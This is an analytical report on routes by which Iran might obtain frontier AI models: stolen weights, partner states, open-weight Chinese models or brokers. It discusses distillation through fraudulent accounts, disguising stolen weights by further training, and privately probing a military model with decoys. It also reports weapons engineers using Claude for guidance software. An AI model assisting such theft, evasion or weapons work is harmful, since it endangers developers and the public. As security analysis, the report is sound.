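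Iran can attack Amazon in Bahrain and still try to hack into an AI company in California, because drone crews and hackers use different skills and equipment. It has kept trying to build up its own AI throughout the conflict. Around 1 December 2026, its first vice-president repeated the top-ten goal at a meeting that approved a new AI roadmap, according to Vestnik Kavkaza.

Iran's strikes on the UAE put at risk the trade route through which it had obtained much of its foreign technology. This suggests that Iran cared more about hurting its opponents than about its supply of chips, but the evidence is weak because the strikes also served many other wartime aims. Better evidence would be a case in which Iranian hackers had access to an AI company's systems and chose to wipe them instead of copying the model, but no such case is publicly known.

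The strikes could even make theft slightly easier. *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amazon helped customers move their work to data centres in other regions after the March attacks. Very large transfers look normal during a hurried move. The UAE's plan to spread its computing over many smaller sites would protect it better against drones, but each site that ran a frontier model would need its own copy of the weights, and someone would have to guard every copy.

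## Would Iran more likely get a model from a partner?

Iran is more likely to get a capable model from a partner country than to steal one, because Chinese companies publish their models and Iran already runs some of them. A partner is much less likely to secretly give Iran the stolen weights of an American model. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and a government with such weights would have good reasons not to share them.

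### Five ways to get a model from someone else

| Route | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A partner hands over stolen weights | Nothing | That any partner has such weights and would share them |
| A partner gives Iran access to a model it hosts | Chinese companies sell access to their models online | Special access for Iran's military or hackers |
| Iran downloads a partner country's open-weight model | Iran's national AI platform has hosted versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese | How large those versions are, and what the military does with them |
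| A partner helps Iran's own hackers | Surveillance technology from Russia and China, and a treaty with Russia that promises exchanges of information | Gifts of hacking tools, or of a way into an AI company |
| Iran buys from criminals or a broker | Brokers have traded in stolen hacking tools and stolen data | That anyone has offered Iran frontier weights |

An American developer's security affects only some of these routes. Someone has to get the weights out of the company before a partner can hand them over or a broker can sell them. But Iran doesn't need a break-in to use a Chinese model that is on sale or free to download.

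### What have partners given Iran before?

North Korea is the best precedent for a partner that shares dangerous technology. It sold Iran Scud missiles in the 1980s, and Iran based its longer-range Shahab-3 on North Korea's Nodong. North Korea had apparently learned to build Scuds by copying Soviet missiles it got from Egypt, and the Soviet Union had little control over where the design went after that. North Korea shared the technology for money and could still make the missiles for itself.

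Russia has often made Iran wait for weapons. Iran ordered the S-300, a Russian air defence system, in 2007, but Russia froze the deal in 2010 after new UN sanctions and delivered the system only in 2016. An Iranian official said in 2023 that the purchase of Su-35 fighter jets was final, but outside observers had seen none in Iran by the time Israel attacked in June 2025.

Surveillance technology has been easier for Iran to get. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023, citing unnamed people, that Russia was helping Iran with digital surveillance. Recorded Future thinks Iran's advances in AI are tied to foreign partnerships, especially Russian work on drones and both Russian and Chinese surveillance systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Decrypting Iran’s AI-Enhanced Operations in Cyberspace* says Chinese exports of facial recognition technology to Iran rose in 2022, the year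 of large protests there.

The treaty that Russia and Iran signed on 17 January 2025 requires little of either side. If one is attacked, the other must not help the attacker, but it doesn't have to defend its partner. The treaty's information security clauses commit the two governments to exchange information, cooperate against cybercrime and share their experience of managing national parts of the internet. Another article calls for closer work between their intelligence services. Russia could pass on hacking tools as part of that work, but the treaty doesn't oblige it to.

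China used to sell Iran finished weapons. Sales peaked in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, when China was selling even more to Iraq, according to Deccan Herald's *How China’s weapons transfers to Iran have evolved over decades*. In the 1990s China helped Iran build missile factories, and Iran copied a Chinese anti-ship missile, the C-802, to make its own. After China voted for UN sanctions in 2006, it mostly supplied parts and materials that also have civilian uses.

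### What did they give and withhold in 2026?

China seems to have sent Iran many drone and missile parts during the war. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on Iranian customs records, that about 1,300 air shipments went to Iran's defence ministry by the end of June, or about seven a day. The goods included GPS devices, electric motors and parts for aircraft engines. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under US sanctions, flew from China four times a week in early March and around 27 times a week by late April.

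US officials also told the Journal that Chinese entities gave Iran satellite images of an American air base in Jordan before and after a deadly missile attack there on 17 July. China has refused to acknowledge this and denies fuelling the conflict. If the officials are right, some Chinese organisations were willing to help Iran attack American forces, which is a serious objection to the idea that China is too cautious to share a model.

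It is less clear whether China supplied finished weapons. In April, CNN reported that US intelligence believed China was preparing to send shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles through other countries to hide their origin (Income Magazine's *Serviciile de informaţii americane sugerează că China pregăteşte un transport de arme*). China called the claim "pure fabrication". In May, President Trump said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had promised him not to arm Iran, while US intelligence agencies warned that deliveries were continuing (Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian service). In July, sources told Reuters about a deal for up to 400 portable air defence systems, worth as much as $70 million and routed through Pakistan (Ynet's *China reportedly plans to send Iran hundreds of missiles despite Trump warning* (2026)). China and Pakistan denied it.

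Russia's wartime help is harder to measure. Recorded Future says Russia supported Iranian military operations, and that this support makes it more likely that AI methods from the war in Ukraine helped Iran's drone attacks. But nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield. Neither Russia nor China openly joined the war.

Partners have mostly sold Iran things they could describe as civilian, deny supplying, or replace from their own factories. The satellite images are the most useful comparison for AI. The supplier gave Iran pictures but kept the satellite and could stop sending more. A partner could similarly let Iran query a model without handing over the files.

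### Does any partner have frontier weights?

The argument that a partner might give Iran a stolen model has four premises:

1. China, Russia or North Korea obtains the weights of a frontier model.
2. It gains more by sharing them with Iran than by keeping them.
3. It can share them without exposing how it got them.
4. Iran can run them.

Iran could probably run at least one copy, so the argument depends on the other three premises.

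No public evidence shows that any of the three governments has the weights of a leading American model. China is probably the most capable of getting them, and a successful theft might never become public. But Chinese companies have gained a lot from American AI without getting weights, including in the two best-known cases.

In distillation, a company trains its own model on a leading model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an average of 4 kilobytes per exchange, that would be about 64 gigabytes, or 6% of a terabyte. Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the collection, because each answer was the kind of text the service normally sends out.

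The White House has also accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. QOSHE's *China’s AI Heist* (2026), a republished Foreign Affairs essay, argues that many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that systematically use distillation. Every major AI provider's terms of service forbid using a model's answers to train a competitor.

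The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from conversations with Claude that people have posted online. The essay is an opinion piece, and acknowledges that China's success is partly due to real ingenuity. It also notes that distillation is acceptable with permission, and that Apple pays Google for the right to distil Gemini.

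Chinese developers and officials reject the charge of theft. DeepSeek said in a 2025 paper in Nature that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers, though some of the web pages it used contained them. In response to US sanctions over stolen trade secrets, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term basic research, investment and open cooperation. It did not address distillation in detail.

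### The Linwei Ding case

The sanctions concerned Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

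While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that said the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to China. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card at Google to make it look as though Ding was at work while he was in China.

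In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that nothing at trial indicated that the people Ding worked with in China had ties to the government.

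In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360, but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding may have been persistent in copying files but disorganised in his plans for them. He got one day less than 12 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and an order to repay more than $189,000.

The US government still treats the case as more than an ordinary theft. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, the startup programme that had given Zhisuan seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over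 US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets out of Google and try to use them in China, but weak evidence that the Chinese government has frontier weights. The files would also have been little use to Iran, because they describe how to run thousands of chips that Iran doesn't have.

### What would a partner gain by sharing?

If China gave Iran a copy of a stolen model, it would keep the original but would no longer be the only foreign state that had it. If Chinese hackers were using the model to find unknown flaws in software, Iran's hackers would find some of the same flaws with their copy. If Iran's hackers then used those flaws to wipe a hospital supplier's computers, software companies would soon fix the flaws.

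By sharing a stolen model with Iran, China would also risk losing its access to later ones. If the American developer learned that Iran had its weights, it would look for the way they got out. Continued access would give China each new model, which is worth far more than one copy that will be out of date in a year.

Iran has little to offer in return for a model beyond what it already sells, and China is the main buyer of its oil. Supplying components also keeps Iran dependent on China, because Iran uses them up and has to order more. A single copy of a model would not create that dependence.

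The retaliation could be expensive for China. Trump threatened an extra 50% tariff on Chinese goods if China sent Iran shoulder-fired missiles. The United States buys roughly $300 billion of Chinese goods a year, so the tariff could come to $150 billion, about 2,000 times the reported value of the missile deal. In practice, trade would fall and American buyers would pay part of the bill, but the cost to China would still far exceed the value of the deal. The United States might well react more strongly if a country it was fighting had a stolen frontier model.

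This argument has limits, because China or its companies seem to have taken such risks anyway. In May the United States sanctioned nine companies and individuals in mainland China and Hong Kong for helping Iran's military, the South China Morning Post reported. The alleged satellite images came two months later. Beijing may have decided that Washington would not carry out its largest threats. Some of the help may have come from companies that acted for profit without asking the government.

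Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so it has less trade with the United States to lose. But its delays in delivering the S-300 air defense system to Iran suggest that it will make Iran wait when other relationships matter more.

North Korea best fits the premise about gains. It has little AI computing of its own, so it would benefit less than China from keeping a model to itself. It needs money, has sold Iran missiles before, and has almost no trade with the US to lose. Even a sale at $100 million, one guess at the price of frontier weights, would bring in about a tenth of what US intelligence says its hackers bring in each year. North Korea also gets workers hired abroad under false names, which could help it get someone inside an AI company. But there is no public case of it obtaining frontier weights.

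### Could a partner hide the source, or control the copies?

Moving the files would be the easy part, because a courier could carry them on one of the many flights from China to Tehran. A model also wouldn't leave the kind of evidence that weapons do. The US Treasury says that an Iranian company obtained thousands of small motors for the IRGC, and that investigators have recovered such motors from drones that were shot down.

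Keeping the gift secret inside Iran would be harder. The Journal's account of the Chinese shipments came from Iranian customs records, and someone published APT35's staff reports online in 2025. American and Israeli intelligence services have penetrated Iranian networks. If they found the model there, the developer could probably recognise it, and investigators would then look for whoever took it.

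China could reduce this risk by disguising the model, either by training it further to change how it answers or by distilling it into a new one. If a Chinese company then published the distilled model, anyone, including Iran, could download it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that it came from a stolen model. This is speculation, but publishing a distilled version would be a safer way for China to share the stolen model's abilities than secretly giving Iran the model itself.

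Iran could also pass the files on. North Korea took years to learn to copy the Scud, while copying a terabyte takes about two hours over a fast office connection. The Houthis in Yemen, one of the armed groups allied with Iran, would be interested in a model. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes a team of weapons engineers in Houthi territory who wrote guidance software with Claude's help. A rocket they tested seems to have failed, and Anthropic did not find that they had a working weapon. But they had also built simulation tools that would keep working offline if they lost access to Claude.

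A partner that wanted to prevent resale could send a sealed server with encrypted weights, or keep the model on its own servers and let Iran connect to it. Either option would give Iran most of the benefit and leave the partner in control. I think handing over the unencrypted weights is therefore the least attractive option for any government except one that mainly wants to be paid.

### Hosted models, borrowed hackers and brokers

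Access to a partner's model would suit China better than Iran. China could read what Iranian officers and hackers typed, and cut them off in a dispute. The service would also fail when Iran lost its connection to the outside world. But Iran's hackers don't always seem to mind being watched. Google found in 2025 that they used its chatbot much more heavily than North Korean, Russian or Chinese hackers did, according to the Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT*. Chinese hackers may have been using Chinese models instead, which Google couldn't have observed.

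A partner could help Iran's hackers by giving them hacking tools or access to an AI company's network. Supplying tools is plausible, given the promises in Iran's treaty with Russia. Sharing access is much less plausible, because a government that could get into a frontier developer's network would want to copy the weights itself, and letting Iranian hackers in as well would make discovery more likely. A partner might accept that risk if it wanted Iran to take the blame.

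Russia and Iran also have some history of distrust. In 2019 British and American agencies said that a Russian group called Turla had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers and used them to spy on other countries. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know. This is the best-documented contact between Russian and Iranian state hackers.

Even open cooperation may not give Iran much ability. A member of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace said in May 2026 that Chinese equipment for throttling the internet had arrived (RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*). But Iran's deputy communications minister said earlier that month that copying China's domestic internet was "in no way feasible", because it depends on a huge home market.

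**Criminals and brokers.** Markets for stolen secrets exist. Reuters (2026) reported that in February 2026 the United States sanctioned four people and three entities over the purchase and distribution of harmful cyber tools. One of them, the Russian broker Operation Zero, bought exploits for unknown software flaws from Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The exploits were supposed to go only to the US government and some of its allies.

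The Williams case closely resembles an employee stealing model weights, since the exploits were tightly held and valuable only while few people had them. But American officials have not publicly named Iran as a buyer of those exploits. Nor have they named it as a buyer from Zhou Shuai, a data broker in Shanghai who sold data from sensitive American networks, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*.

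A broker would have some trouble selling weights, because the buyer wants to test the model before paying and the seller doesn't want to hand over the files first. The seller could solve this by letting the buyer send the model questions over the internet. The buyer would still risk the seller selling the same files to others or publishing them, so the price would probably be well below the value of an exclusive copy, and Iran might be able to afford it.

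### Why steal what China gives away?

Downloading an open-weight model takes no hacking, payment or favour, and nobody can take the files back. Analysts told the Financial Times that Iran has built much of its AI on open-source and locally designed models, which it runs on closed networks. Leeron Walter, head of strategy at the data protection company Teramind, told Fortune (2026) in March that Iran doesn't need a Western company's service for AI-assisted attacks, because it can download models such as Llama or DeepSeek.

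These models weaken the case for stealing weights because they lag by only about 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, by the British estimate. A slow transfer at 100 kilobytes per second would take almost four months. By the time it finished, a published model might be a few days to about three months away from matching the stolen one. A faster theft, or the theft of a model that its developer had not yet released, would preserve more of the lead.

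They weaken the case for a secret gift even more. China would risk its relations with the United States and its access to future models to give Iran a few months' advantage. Iran would probably do better to ask for chips, which it can't download and which would let it run more copies of the models it already has.

A Chinese open model wouldn't give Iran everything that stolen American weights would. Iran couldn't embarrass Washington by publishing it, and would learn less from it about the AI that its opponents use. The Financial Times reports that the American military has used Claude to interpret intelligence and suggest strikes. With Claude's weights, Iran could privately test which decoys or false reports mislead the model, as many times as it liked. Some of those that misled an open model might also mislead Claude, but Iran couldn't be sure. Even the stolen weights would be an imperfect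 guide if the military used a different version of Claude.

The supply of free models also depends on decisions in China and the United States. Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, or Beijing could tell them to. If American developers prevented distillation, Chinese models might fall further behind. Iran would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but stolen American weights would then be worth more to both Iran and China.
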